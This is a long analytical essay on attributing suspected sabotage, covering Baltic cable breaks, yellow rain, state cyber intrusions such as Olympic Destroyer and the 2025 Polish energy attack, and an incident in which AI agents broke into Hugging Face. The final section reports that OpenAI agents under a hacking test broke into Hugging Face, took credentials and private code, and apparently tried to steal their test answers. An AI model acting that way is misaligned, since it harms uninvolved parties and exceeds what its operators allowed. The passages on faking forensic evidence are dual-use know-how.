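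Ruling out an attack didn't end the argument over blame. The Citizen describes a political dispute over whether Spain relied too heavily on renewable energy, which the government denied. Power companies and the grid operator also had large sums at stake, depending on how the blame was divided. ENTSO-E's investigation was partly protected from these interests because its 49-member panel included regulators as well as grid operators, and its chairs were experts from two operators unaffected by the blackout. Still, the association's members include the operators whose voltage control was in question.

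### Anchors in the Baltic

Investigators of the Baltic cable breaks usually know within hours which ship was responsible. They compare when each cable failed with ships' positions, then look for a drag mark on the seabed. It is harder to work out what the crew knew, what they intended, and whether anyone had given them orders.

#### The *Eagle S*

On Christmas Day 2024, the oil tanker *Eagle S* left a Russian port and crossed the Gulf of Finland. Its port-side anchor fell to the seabed and the ship kept going. Helsinki District Court's *Judgment of the District Court of Helsinki in the Eagle S case* (2025) sets out the prosecutors' timeline:

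| Finnish time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:26 | The anchor damages EstLink 2, a power cable between Finland and Estonia |
| 15:20 | Finnish authorities call the ship, and its officers reply that both anchors are up |
| 18:04–18:44 | The anchor damages four telecommunications cables |
| About 18:50 | The crew retrieve the chain on Finnish orders |

Politicians reached a conclusion quickly. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said the incident was "definitely" linked to Russia, and after two cables broke in November the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, had said that nobody believed it was an accident. Miller, Dixon and Stanley-Becker report both statements in *Officials say undersea cable damage result of accidents, not Russian sabotage*. "Linked" could mean several things, since the ship was carrying Russian oil and so was linked to Russia whether or not anybody in Moscow wanted a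 cable cut.

The evidence before the court included the ship's voyage recorder data, transcripts of radio calls, WhatsApp messages, weather reports and inspections of the anchor machinery. Prosecutors described a worn brake, a loose chain stopper and a rusted steel cable that somebody had attached to the wrong part of the winch. These faults could have let the anchor fall without anyone releasing it, and prosecutors said that this had happened. They accused three officers of knowing about the bad equipment and of failing to find out why the ship had slowed down so much. They never alleged that the officers meant to cut cables or were following orders.

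The officers replied that the chief engineer had blamed the engine for the loss of speed, that the weather might have contributed, and that they had answered the radio call in good faith because nobody had lowered an anchor. In October 2025 the court found that the securing mechanism had failed, but it dismissed the case without deciding whether the officers were guilty. *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (Helsinki District Court, 2025) explains that only the courts of the ship's flag state or the officers' home countries could try them, because the incident counted as one of navigation.

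In August 2026 an appeal court overturned that ruling, according to The Record's *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks*. The court accepted that the first drop could have been an accident but held that what followed the 15:20 call could not. The distinction is useful to investigators because an event can begin by accident and continue deliberately. Twenty months after the break, no court had decided whether the officers were guilty, and they had left Finland.

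#### The *Fitburg*

The next such case led to convictions. Early on December 31, 2025, a telecommunications company reported a fault in a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn, and Finnish border guards found the cargo ship *Fitburg* with its anchor chain in the sea (gCaptain, *Baltic Shadow Games*). On November 5, 2026, a Helsinki court sentenced the Russian captain to three and a half years in prison and the Azerbaijani boatswain, who was responsible for the anchor, to two years and ten months. Reuters' *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026) reports that both men deny wrongdoing and that the captain will appeal.

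Some of the physical evidence differed from that in the *Eagle S* case. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), the court found that the anchor's locking mechanism worked and that the anchor was up when the ship left St Petersburg. The drag mark ran back to the edge of Russian waters. The ship dragged its chain and part of the anchor for about 130 kilometres across nine cables and a gas pipeline, damaging two of the cables. It kept going for about two hours after the Finnish authorities first called.

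The prosecutors did not allege that the captain had ordered the anchor lowered or that the boatswain had helped lower it. The court inferred intent from what the men must have known and from their decision to carry on, and it even found that the purpose was to cause society as much harm as possible. How the anchor came down is also less certain than the prison sentences suggest. Demokraatti reports that someone lowered it, while Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, reports that the court found it "fell or was lowered".

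The Fitburg verdict is the best public evidence so far that a crew in the Baltic damaged cables on purpose, though an appeal court may disagree. It is much weaker evidence of Russian state involvement. *Приговор по делу Fitburg* (Савенко, 2026), an article on a Russian trade site, points out that the court's public statement does not establish that any Russian state body was involved, and that neither the captain's nationality nor the port of departure can identify who ordered the act. The site is not a neutral source, but it is right on this point. The article also notes that in February 2025 Swedish prosecutors concluded that another ship, the *Vezhen*, had broken a cable with its anchor through a combination of weather, faulty equipment and crew errors, not sabotage.

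#### What the intelligence agencies think

In January 2025, before the *Fitburg* incident, officials from the United States and several European countries told Miller and colleagues that three recent cases were probably accidents involving inexperienced crews and poorly maintained ships. They cited intercepted communications and other secret evidence. In August 2026 The Record reported that European officials were increasingly confident of this view. All of the officials spoke anonymously, and none of the intercepts is public, so outsiders can't judge how strongly the lack of an intercepted order suggests an accident.

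Pekka Toveri, a former head of Finnish military intelligence, told Miller and colleagues that the accident theory was "total B.S." He argued that a dropped anchor would pull a ship noticeably off course, and that deniability is the whole point of such operations. The first argument is good, because officers ought to notice if their ship drags an anchor for hours. The second is weaker. If neither a skilled covert operation nor an accident leaves proof, the lack of proof supports neither explanation.

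Mike Plunkett of Janes, a defence-intelligence company, called the chance of three accidental anchor drops in the region since 2023 "vanishingly small". That chance depends on how often ships drop anchors by accident, which nobody seems to have measured for the ships in question. If such accidents were independent and happened once every five years on average, the chance of three or more within the roughly 14 months spanned by these cases would be about 1 in 500. At one a year, it would be about 1 in 9. The rate could easily have risen after 2022, when a fleet of old and badly maintained tankers began carrying sanctioned Russian oil through shallow water full of cables. In March 2025 an official of Supo, Finland's civilian intelligence service, made this point about the number of ships, according to The Star's *Finland's secret service says frequency of cable incidents is 'exceptional'* (2025).

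Finland's own agencies disagree about whether Russia is deliberately damaging infrastructure on the Baltic seabed. In January 2026 its military intelligence review judged that Russia would probably keep aiming to damage cables and pipelines there, according to Reuters' *Finland warns Russia likely to continue damaging Baltic Sea infrastructure* (2026). In March Supo explained why it doubted this. *The Finnish Intelligence Agency Skeptical That Russia Is Sabotaging Cables* (2026), a blog post that quotes the agency's review at length, gives Supo's main arguments: Russia depends on free shipping through the Baltic, most of its internet traffic to the West runs through cables there, and the anchor incidents have damaged Russian infrastructure too.

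Supo's reasoning makes a deliberate Russian campaign less likely, but states sometimes act against their interests, and a local commander's interests may differ from the Kremlin's. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) reports that, according to Western officials, the Russian military tested new technology for disabling undersea cables in 2026. If so, Russia wants to be able to cut cables, and investigators should take sabotage more seriously in future cases. But the test is weak evidence about why an anchor fell from a rusty winch in 2024.

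### Yellow rain

The oldest of these disputes has lasted more than forty years. In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft spraying a yellow substance on their villages, and said that people then fell ill and some died. Similar accounts came from Cambodia. On September 13, 1981, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia, and his government accused the Soviet Union of supplying the weapon. The evidence he cited was a leaf and a stem from Cambodia. A university laboratory had found unusual levels of trichothecenes in them, which are poisons that certain moulds produce.

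Other scientists examined the yellow spots under a microscope and found that they were largely pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several colleagues proposed in 1983 that the spots were bee faeces. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, showed that the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested the protein inside, and that they came from plants bees visit in the region. Giant Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate, flying too high for people below to notice them. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a bee biologist, went to Thailand in 1984 and were caught in a shower of bee faeces.

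The remaining evidence weakened as well. The US Army's own laboratory tested many more samples and could not confirm the toxins, and British government chemists found none in theirs. An American team in Bangkok re-interviewed refugees between 1983 and 1985, and some witnesses changed their accounts or turned out to be repeating what others had told them. Earlier interviewers had mostly sought out people who reported attacks, so they had little idea how common the same symptoms were among refugees who reported none.

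People who still defend the charge don't usually deny that bees made many of the spots, but they argue that bee faeces don't kill people, that laboratories reported trichothecenes in blood and tissue from alleged victims, and that some refugees' accounts matched other information about military flights. Some US officials suggested at the time that the attackers had mixed pollen into the weapon, which would be odd and wouldn't explain why the pollen was digested. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reanalysed declassified records in 2007 and concluded that a chemical or toxin attack of some kind explained the evidence better than bees did. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

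The bee explanation is very strong for the yellow spots but much weaker for the illnesses, which could have come from disease, hunger, conventional weapons or some chemical that nobody sampled. But the public charge was that the yellow substance contained a specific toxin, and without the spots that charge depends on a few laboratory results that other laboratories couldn't reproduce. To get better evidence, investigators would have had to reach the villages within days and collect blood samples from healthy neighbours for comparison, but Laos did not let United Nations investigators in.

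### Four cases and no base rate

In each case the first suspicion rested on something real: a login from a Russian address, a sudden blackout, a ship from a Russian port, or a yellow substance on leaves. Those who reached the wrong conclusion hadn't asked how often such things happen without an enemy's involvement. The best answers came from ordinary sources that the first accusers hadn't consulted, such as the contractor whose name was on the login or a specialist in pollen. How long it took to get an answer depended largely on access. The FBI could enter an Illinois water utility and Finnish police could board a ship, but nobody could inspect a Laotian village during a war.

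Investigators were also much better at establishing what had physically happened than whether anyone intended it. A strong physical finding can easily be mistaken for proof of intent. The drag mark on the seabed proves that the *Fitburg*'s anchor went over the cables, but it would look the same whether the captain dragged the anchor deliberately or by mistake.

These cases don't show how often a suspected attack turns out to be real. They are well known because they led to long inquiries, court files or decades of argument, and false alarms that embarrass a government get more study than suspicions that fade. Other cases would give a different impression, since investigators have confirmed deliberate attacks on power systems, including one on Polish energy sites. Even in the Baltic, the famous cases are the ones in which a suspicious ship was nearby.

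As of 2026, no published study seems to have followed a full set of suspected sabotage cases and counted how many of them investigators later confirmed. The closest evidence is on cable faults in general. *Is it sabotage?*, by the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, found a slight rise in publicly known faults in 2024, but nothing outside historical norms except a few more than usual in the Baltic. Its count leaves out undisclosed faults and doesn't separate accidents from attacks. Pekka Turunen, the head of Finnish military intelligence, said of the Baltic alone that "the change is real", according to Internazionale's *Russia likely to keep trying to damage Baltic Sea infrastructure, Finland says* (2026). Both can be right, because a few extra breaks in one small sea barely affect a worldwide total.

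A proper study would have to list cases when someone first suspected sabotage, before anyone knew the outcome. It would also need a stable definition of "suspected". The Finnish military attributes part of the recent rise in suspicious incidents on land to greater vigilance and a lower threshold for reporting them. A lower threshold adds weaker cases, which reduces the share that investigators will confirm. Many cases would also stay unresolved. If investigators confirmed 10 out of 100 suspicions, rejected 50 and left 40 unresolved, the true share of sabotage could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, even if every verdict was correct.

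## How a cyber intrusion is traced to a state

After ruling out an accident, investigators still have to link the damaged computer to a government. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide this work into three levels. At the technical level, specialists establish how the intruder got in and what the malicious software did. At the operational level, analysts reconstruct the whole operation and profile the attacker. At the strategic level, officials judge who was responsible, what they wanted and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next. Investigators can establish from a log which password the intruder used, but they need hypotheses and judgement to work out the motive.

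Investigators go back and forth between the levels as new facts suggest new explanations, so Rid and Buchanan offer no checklist. An intelligence service may learn of an operation before the victim notices it. How hard a government looks depends largely on the damage, so minor intrusions often get little or no investigation. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that much of the significant activity now has a named culprit, though the work remains tedious.

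### Collecting traces

Investigators copy the victim's disks, memory and logs, save any malicious programs, and ask hosting and telephone companies for their records. They must work quickly because attackers delete evidence and repair crews can destroy what is left. On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland, including a plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, by Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reconstructs the intrusion at that plant. Maintenance work was under way when a turbine shut down, so the plant first blamed a contractor's engineers. Staff got the controllers running again by restoring their factory settings, which deleted the logs. The intruder had also wrecked the device used to get in, and a laboratory could recover nothing from it.

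The investigators first suspected that the device had been open to the internet, but a check of Polish internet addresses ruled this out. They then learned that it contained a SIM card for an electricity distributor's private mobile network. Logs from the mobile company helped them trace the connection to a router at a wind farm. The intruder had also broken into and reset this router, but its old software kept a list of logins through the reset. The analysis took more than three months and established the intruder's route but not their identity.

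### Grouping intrusions into a cluster

A single intrusion seldom contains enough evidence to identify anyone, so analysts look for other intrusions that the same people may have carried out. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) sets out a method for this. It describes each step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. In the invented outage, the capability is the hidden program, the infrastructure is the rented server in country A, the victim is the utility, and the adversary is left blank. Most of these four features are usually blank at first, and the blanks show analysts what they still need to find out. Each feature also has its own confidence value, so an analyst can record that the server is certain but its user is only a guess.

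The model is named after the diamond whose corners are its four features. Analysts move along the edges from known features to unknown ones, which they call pivoting. If the server in A also sent commands to a computer at a shipping company, that company is probably another victim. A program on its network may contain the address of another server, which may lead to more victims. Analysts arrange the events at each victim in order, compare the sequences, and group intrusions that share enough features. Caltagirone and colleagues call the result an activity group, but the more common term is activity cluster. It means a set of intrusions that analysts judge to be the work of one group, before they say who the group is.

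What counts as "enough" depends on what the cluster is for, and in the model, analysts decide this before they start grouping. An analyst who wants to block attacks might group them by shared servers, while one studying malware authors might group them by shared code. If two hacking teams buy programs from the same developer, these choices produce different clusters from the same intrusions. When an analyst wrongly adds an intrusion to a cluster, its servers and programs become part of the cluster's profile and lead analysts to add more intrusions that don't belong there. Caltagirone and colleagues include a later step for redefining groups.

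### What attackers can fake, and at what cost

Programs that share code may have the same author, but programmers also copy from public tools, leaked tools and each other. Some similarities exist only because the programs do the same job. An unusual piece of code that has never circulated is much better evidence than names, comments or error messages, though a skilled imitator could, with a lot of work, rebuild it from the finished program.

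**Infrastructure.** Two intrusions that use the same server at the same time probably have the same operator. The name and email address used to rent the server are weak evidence because the customer can invent them, and its location may be weak evidence too. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the Polish attackers had used a server belonging to a children's programming school in Vladivostok, which they had probably hacked. The way a group sets up dozens of machines is harder to imitate, particularly if nobody has published the pattern. But a skilled intelligence service can take over another group's machines. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had used an Iranian group's servers and tools to spy on other countries, so its victims would have found genuine Iranian infrastructure.

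An intrusion team's habits, known as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), can last for years because changing them means retraining people. One such habit is the order in which a team searches a network. But security companies publish these habits, and both people and AI agents can copy them. Many are also the easiest way to get something done. For example, any intruder who has an administrator's password and wants to erase all of a company's computers might think of using Group Policy, a Windows feature that lets an administrator install a program on every one of them.

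**Working hours.** Analysts can plot when a group logs in or builds its programs and look for a time zone where those times fall within office hours. At best this narrows the search to one time zone, which several countries may share. Moscow has the same time as Istanbul and Riyadh all year and as Kyiv in summer. A developer can falsify a program's build time in seconds, but keeping up a false working day for months means working at night, so a long record of live activity is better evidence. A short record is nearly worthless as evidence. ESET lists three build times for the data-erasing program used in the Polish attack, all between 13:17 and 14:10. If these are in universal time, as build times normally are, they fit an afternoon in London, Warsaw or Moscow. The attackers also built two of the three versions in a hurry after an earlier one failed, so the times reflect the course of the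 attack more than the attackers' usual working hours.

**Targets.** The choice of victims may suggest who benefits, and it is hard to fake over a long campaign because the attacker has to spend effort on victims of no use to it. But many states want the same secrets, and analysts can easily reason in a circle. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) found that about 77% of published attacks by Sandworm, a Russian group, had Ukrainian victims. If analysts attributed some of those attacks to Sandworm partly because the victims were Ukrainian, the figure overstates how strongly a Ukrainian victim points to Sandworm in the next case.

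### Rival explanations

When a new intrusion resembles a known cluster, the same group may have returned, an imitator may have read a report about the group, two groups may have the same supplier, or one group may have handed its access to another. Analysts look for evidence that would differ between these explanations. For example, an imitator who relied on published reports should match the published traits and get some of the unpublished ones wrong. This gives security companies a reason to withhold a few details, although outsiders then can't check the comparison.

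Analysts often skip testing other explanations or do it badly. In February 2013 the US security company Mandiant published a report linking a cluster it called APT1 to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Its evidence included internet addresses registered in the part of Shanghai where the unit had its headquarters. In 97% of the 1,905 connections that Mandiant observed, the intruders used Shanghai addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese. The security writer Jeffrey Carr objected that the evidence fitted other explanations that Mandiant hadn't seriously tested, such as other hackers in a city of more than 20 million people. US prosecutors, at least, seemed to think Mandiant had a good case, since in 2014 they charged five of the unit's officers with hacking. But Carr was right about the method, because many observations can firmly establish a location and still be weak evidence of which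 organisation there is responsible.

### From a cluster to an organisation

A cluster is only a label for a set of intrusions. Analysts usually need evidence about the people involved to connect it to a specific government or military unit.

Operators' mistakes are one source of evidence. The FBI's director, James Comey, said in 2015 that the hackers who attacked Sony Pictures had several times failed to hide their real internet addresses, and that only North Korea used those addresses. Members of APT1 logged in to personal social media accounts from the machines they used for attacks. Such slips can be staged, but convincing ones are hard to stage. For example, a forger would have to break into a ministry's network to appear to connect from it.

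Intelligence services can also watch the hackers directly. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that a Dutch intelligence service had entered the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian group, in 2014. The Dutch also took control of a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' room and compared the faces of people going in with those of known Russian spies. Few forgers could fake evidence like that. Intercepted messages are strong evidence for the same reason, unless the senders know somebody is listening.

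Human sources can explain who gave an order and why, which camera footage can't show, but they may lie for money or work for the other side. Ordinary paperwork sometimes helps. In 2018 the Netherlands caught four Russian military intelligence officers with Wi-Fi hacking equipment near the headquarters of the chemical weapons watchdog and expelled them. One of them had kept a taxi receipt for a trip from a street beside their agency's barracks to a Moscow airport.

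Governments seldom publish the evidence that links a cluster of intrusions to a state, so readers of a public attribution often see only the comparisons of code and servers. Those comparisons support the weaker conclusion that the intrusions are related.

### Olympic Destroyer

During the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on February 9, 2018, the stadium's Wi-Fi failed and the official website went down, so some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Hackers had released a program, later called Olympic Destroyer, that stole passwords, used them to spread through the network and disabled the computers it reached. North Korea had attacked South Korean networks before. Russia had a grievance, because the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping and let its athletes compete only as neutrals.

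Within days, security companies had found similarities with the tools of several countries' hackers. Cisco's research team, Talos, noticed that a file name and the method of erasing files resembled those of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Another company, Intezer, found fragments of code also used by Chinese groups, although some of these came from a password-stealing tool that anyone can download. The program spread in a similar way to earlier attacks that many analysts blamed on Russia. Talos warned that some of the resemblances could be deliberate.

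The most impressive evidence against North Korea came from the Rich header, a hidden block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into the programs they build. The header lists the tools and versions the developer used, so it can serve as a sort of fingerprint. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that the header in Olympic Destroyer's erasing component exactly matched that of an older Lazarus program and no other file in their collection, harmless or malicious.

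Then one of the researchers, Igor Soumenkov, compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the developer had used a version of Microsoft's tools from the late 1990s. But the program contained code that only a version from 2010 would have added. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into this one. Kaspersky published the finding on March 8. As a Russian company, it had an obvious interest in the outcome, but other researchers had the same files and could check the mismatch.

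A more careful forger could have produced a genuine header by building the program with the old tools. Shared code can come from a common supplier and shared habits from coincidence, but a header that doesn't match its program is very hard to explain innocently. The discovery turned the best evidence against North Korea into evidence that someone wanted to frame it, though it didn't show who. The North Koreans could have planted a clumsy forgery to look framed, but they would have had to expect someone to check the header.

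The case against Russia came from other evidence. On February 24, before Kaspersky's discovery, anonymous US officials told *The Washington Post* that Russian military spies were responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, later traced infected documents to the servers behind them, and those servers to a web domain that hackers had used against US state election boards in 2016. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six alleged officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security companies call that unit's hackers Sandworm.

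### The attack on Polish energy sites

On December 29, 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). CERT Polska later added a smaller heating plant to the list. The attackers damaged equipment and cut communications, but no customers lost power or heat. Polish officials had already blamed Russia, according to Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland’s Energy Grid Used a Wiper*, when ESET (2026) became the first company to name a particular group. Within about a week, investigators publicly disagreed about which part of the Russian state was responsible.

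| Investigator | Group named | Main published basis | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska | Static Tundra, linked to the FSB | Hacked servers and routers | None given |
| ESET | Sandworm, linked to the GRU, for the erasing program only | Code, TTPs and targets | Medium |
| Dragos | ELECTRUM, which overlaps with Sandworm | Its work at an affected organisation, without the details | Moderate |

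CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* bases its attribution on the hacked servers and Cisco routers the intruders worked through. Using commercial records of internet traffic, the team found more hacked devices with almost identical characteristics and reconstructed how they communicated. This network largely overlapped with the one Cisco and the FBI had described as Static Tundra's. That cluster was also known for its interest in energy companies and its ability to attack industrial equipment. Other analysts have linked it to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, but CERT Polska's chapter on attribution names only the cluster. The chapter adds that this would be the first publicly described case of the group destroying anything, which is a reason for somewhat more caution about the attribution.

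ESET relied on DynoWiper, a program the attackers used to try to erase computers at the large heating plant, where ESET's security software blocked it. ESET compared it with ZOV, an earlier program used in Ukraine that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both programs skip certain folders and treat large files differently from small ones. In both cases the attackers distributed the program through Group Policy, using scripts with similar functions. ESET also noted that Sandworm often attacks energy companies, has spied on Polish ones, and was the only recently active group that it knew of that had used data-wiping programs against targets in the European Union.

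CERT Polska made a similar comparison and thought the resemblance too weak to attribute DynoWiper to any earlier family. The published details tend to support its caution. An erasing program has to skip the main Windows folders at first, or the computer will crash before the erasing is done, and overwriting only parts of large files saves time. Two programmers could easily arrive at both ideas independently. DynoWiper leaves out a space in the name of a standard folder. The same mistake in ZOV would have been a useful link, but ZOV's list has the name right. ESET itself found no strong similarity between the code of the two distribution scripts.

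The attackers used another program, LazyWiper, at the manufacturer. CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it. Some of the code comments make no sense, and its method of overwriting files, apparently meant to save time, is slower than overwriting them completely. CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in the script and concluded that it was useless for attribution.

*Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, a report by the US industrial security company Dragos, attributes the attack to ELECTRUM, the group Dragos also blames for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Dragos helped respond to the Polish attack, so it may have seen evidence that the others lacked. But its fuller report, *ELECTRUM*, omits the details of that work to protect its customers, so outsiders can't judge how much those details add.

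CERT Polska has the better public case, mainly because it traced machines used against several victims and at several stages of the attack. Neither side rules out the other's suspect. CERT Polska couldn't determine whether Sandworm had taken part. ESET admitted it didn't know how the intruders first got in, and that another group might have done the preparatory work. In July 2026 MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking techniques, still listed both attributions.

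### One state, several units

An analyst can be surer of which country carried out an attack than of which unit did. Suppose an analyst gives the FSB's group a 55% chance of having carried out the Polish attack, the GRU's group 35%, and everyone else 10%. The analyst is then 90% sure that Russia did it. New evidence could shift probability from one Russian agency to the other without changing the 90%.

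The agencies may also have worked together. ESET says that in 2025 another group, UAC-0099, broke into Ukrainian networks and then passed selected targets to Sandworm. Livingston, an analyst at Dragos, describes a similar partnership in which one group, KAMACITE, gains access to networks and another, ELECTRUM, carries out the destruction. A handover in Poland would explain why the servers resembled one group's and the malware resembled another's. But CERT Polska found that the overlap with Static Tundra's network continued into the destructive phase, including the connections the attackers used to deliver the erasing programs. Sandworm would therefore have had to take over the servers along with the access, or work alongside the people running them.

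Two agencies can enter the same network separately. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike found hackers from two Russian services inside the computers of the US Democratic National Committee, and saw no sign that either knew about the other. The intruders at the large Polish plant had access from at least March 2025, so a second team had plenty of time to enter, but there is no published evidence that one did.

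Agreement about the state is only as good as the evidence that ties each cluster to it. The conclusion that Russians were involved depends on earlier investigations, because nothing in DynoWiper or the hacked routers establishes it by itself. If an imitator carried out the attack, both attributions could be wrong. Sandworm's methods are public, and so were descriptions of Static Tundra's routers by August 2025, but an imitator would still have had a lot of work to do to hack a similar set of devices and operate them in a similar way.

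Knowing which unit was responsible affects what defenders should expect next. According to GDN Online, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that the FSB attribution, if correct, would mean that a group known for long-term spying had moved on to causing damage. Energy companies that had found the group in their networks and assumed it was only stealing secrets would then have to prepare for sabotage. If Sandworm did it, the attack was closer to what that group had been doing in Ukraine for a decade.

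### When several reports agree

Whether agreement among security companies confirms an attribution depends on how much of their evidence they share, though officials often treat it as confirmation. Suarez-Roman and colleagues provide the broadest measurement of this overlap so far. They collected 13,308 public reports from two decades and used a language model to extract the hackers, victims, motives and technical details from each. Their 1,626 "vendors" are mostly security companies but also include government agencies and news sites.

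For groups that two vendors both covered, the overlap is the number of details found in both vendors' reports divided by the number found in either. If each vendor lists ten details and four are the same, the overlap is 4 out of 16, or 25%. The average overlap was 23.4% among the 30 vendors with the most reports and 1.3% among all vendors, most of which cover only a few groups. Some pairs of large vendors overlapped by more than 75%. Even for the 100 groups that appear most often, the best single vendor typically supplied less than 30% of the published information.

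Most of these figures suggest that the industry does not repeat itself, contrary to what the study's title implies. Vendors usually describe different victims and techniques, perhaps because they have customers in different places. Agreement between two of them is therefore more valuable when each relied on its own observations. Pairs with high overlap deserve more suspicion because they may see the same networks or read the same reports. In either case, their agreement should count for much less than two independent findings.

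Low overlap doesn't prove independence, though. Two companies can describe entirely different victims and both call the attacker Lazarus because an earlier report did. The study measured how much the details overlapped but didn't trace where the attributions came from. It also treated different names as different groups, so some apparent differences may arise only because the industry often gives one group several names. Its sources are mostly Western and all public, so it leaves out the private reports that governments and large companies buy.

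The language model also sometimes added details from its training that were not in the report. In one case it listed financial gain as an attacker's motive, although the report mentioned no motive, apparently because the group had links to another that was known to steal money. The researchers counted such answers as errors, and in a check of 100 reports about 95% of the extracted details were correct. But an analyst who relied on such a summary would mistake the group's reputation for a new finding.

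In the Polish case, ESET and Dragos both attribute the intrusion to Sandworm or a group close to it. ESET's evidence is public, but most of Dragos' isn't, so a reader can't tell whether the two findings are independent or rest largely on the same evidence. The MITRE entry adds no independent finding, because it summarises the published reports and lists Dragos analysts as contributors.

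## Intrusions run by AI agents and traces made by AI

The investigators of the Polish attack disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible, but they were all looking for a team of people who had chosen the target. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online, investigated an intrusion that apparently no person had intended. AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had broken into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of their hacking ability. For several days, neither company knew whose agents they were.

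### The intruder at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and blamed an autonomous system of AI agents. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used its own AI agents to put more than 17,000 recorded events in order, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The company had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run privately.

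Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also didn't know which model powered the agents. It mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model tricked into ignoring its rules and a downloadable model with no restrictions. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. The true answer was missing from Hugging Face's list, as it was for many of the attacks in the DEFCON hacking contest.

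OpenAI read the announcement without recognising its own agents. As a customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to investigate agents on its research network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in a stranger's account at another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same.

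The matching credentials weren't conclusive by themselves, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where two different thieves could have found them. But Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had found the stranger's storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. It is very unlikely that all three would match by chance.

The server name alone would have been a poor basis for accusing OpenAI. OpenAI's agents could have carried out the attack, someone else could have hacked OpenAI and worked from its network, or the attacker could have planted the name. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own logs which had happened, but OpenAI could check what its agents had been doing.

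### What the logs could show

On July 27, six days after OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility, Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). It covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. That pace is good evidence that a machine carried out the intrusion, but it doesn't help identify the machine's owner. Working hours are also useless as a clue, because an agent can run day and night.

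While shutting the intruder out, Hugging Face was fortunate to retrieve some of the agents' own logs from an outside computer that they had used as a base. It could compare the commands in those logs with records from its own platform. Hugging Face published no error rate for the AI reconstruction, but this comparison should catch many events that a model might invent.

| Question | Hugging Face's public account on July 16 | What OpenAI later added |
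|---|---|---|
| Did anything abnormal happen? | Yes, an intrusion | Related activity on OpenAI's own network |
| Was it deliberate? | The agents' actions were purposeful | OpenAI had not intended the break-in |
| Which machines did it? | Many short-lived sandboxes and public services | OpenAI's research network |
| Who operated them? | Unknown | OpenAI, which was running a test |
| Did a state direct it? | Unknown | No sign that one did |

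The agents' targets were an ambiguous clue to their purpose. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain hacking challenges and solutions, an odd choice for a spy. But they also took passwords for Hugging Face's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories, which a foreign intelligence service would value. Hugging Face now believes the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. That explanation fits the logs well, but it is much easier to think of if you already know the agents were being tested.

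Schneier, a security specialist, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and says the result would have been an international crisis. The logs could have been identical. US officials would have seen a fast, skilled intruder stealing credentials and source code, and perhaps the name of a Chinese server. The explanation that a test had gone wrong would have depended on the Chinese company's word, and many officials would probably have dismissed it as a cover story. They would have had some reason to, since a state that had ordered the theft could give the same explanation.

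### Relying on the operator's account

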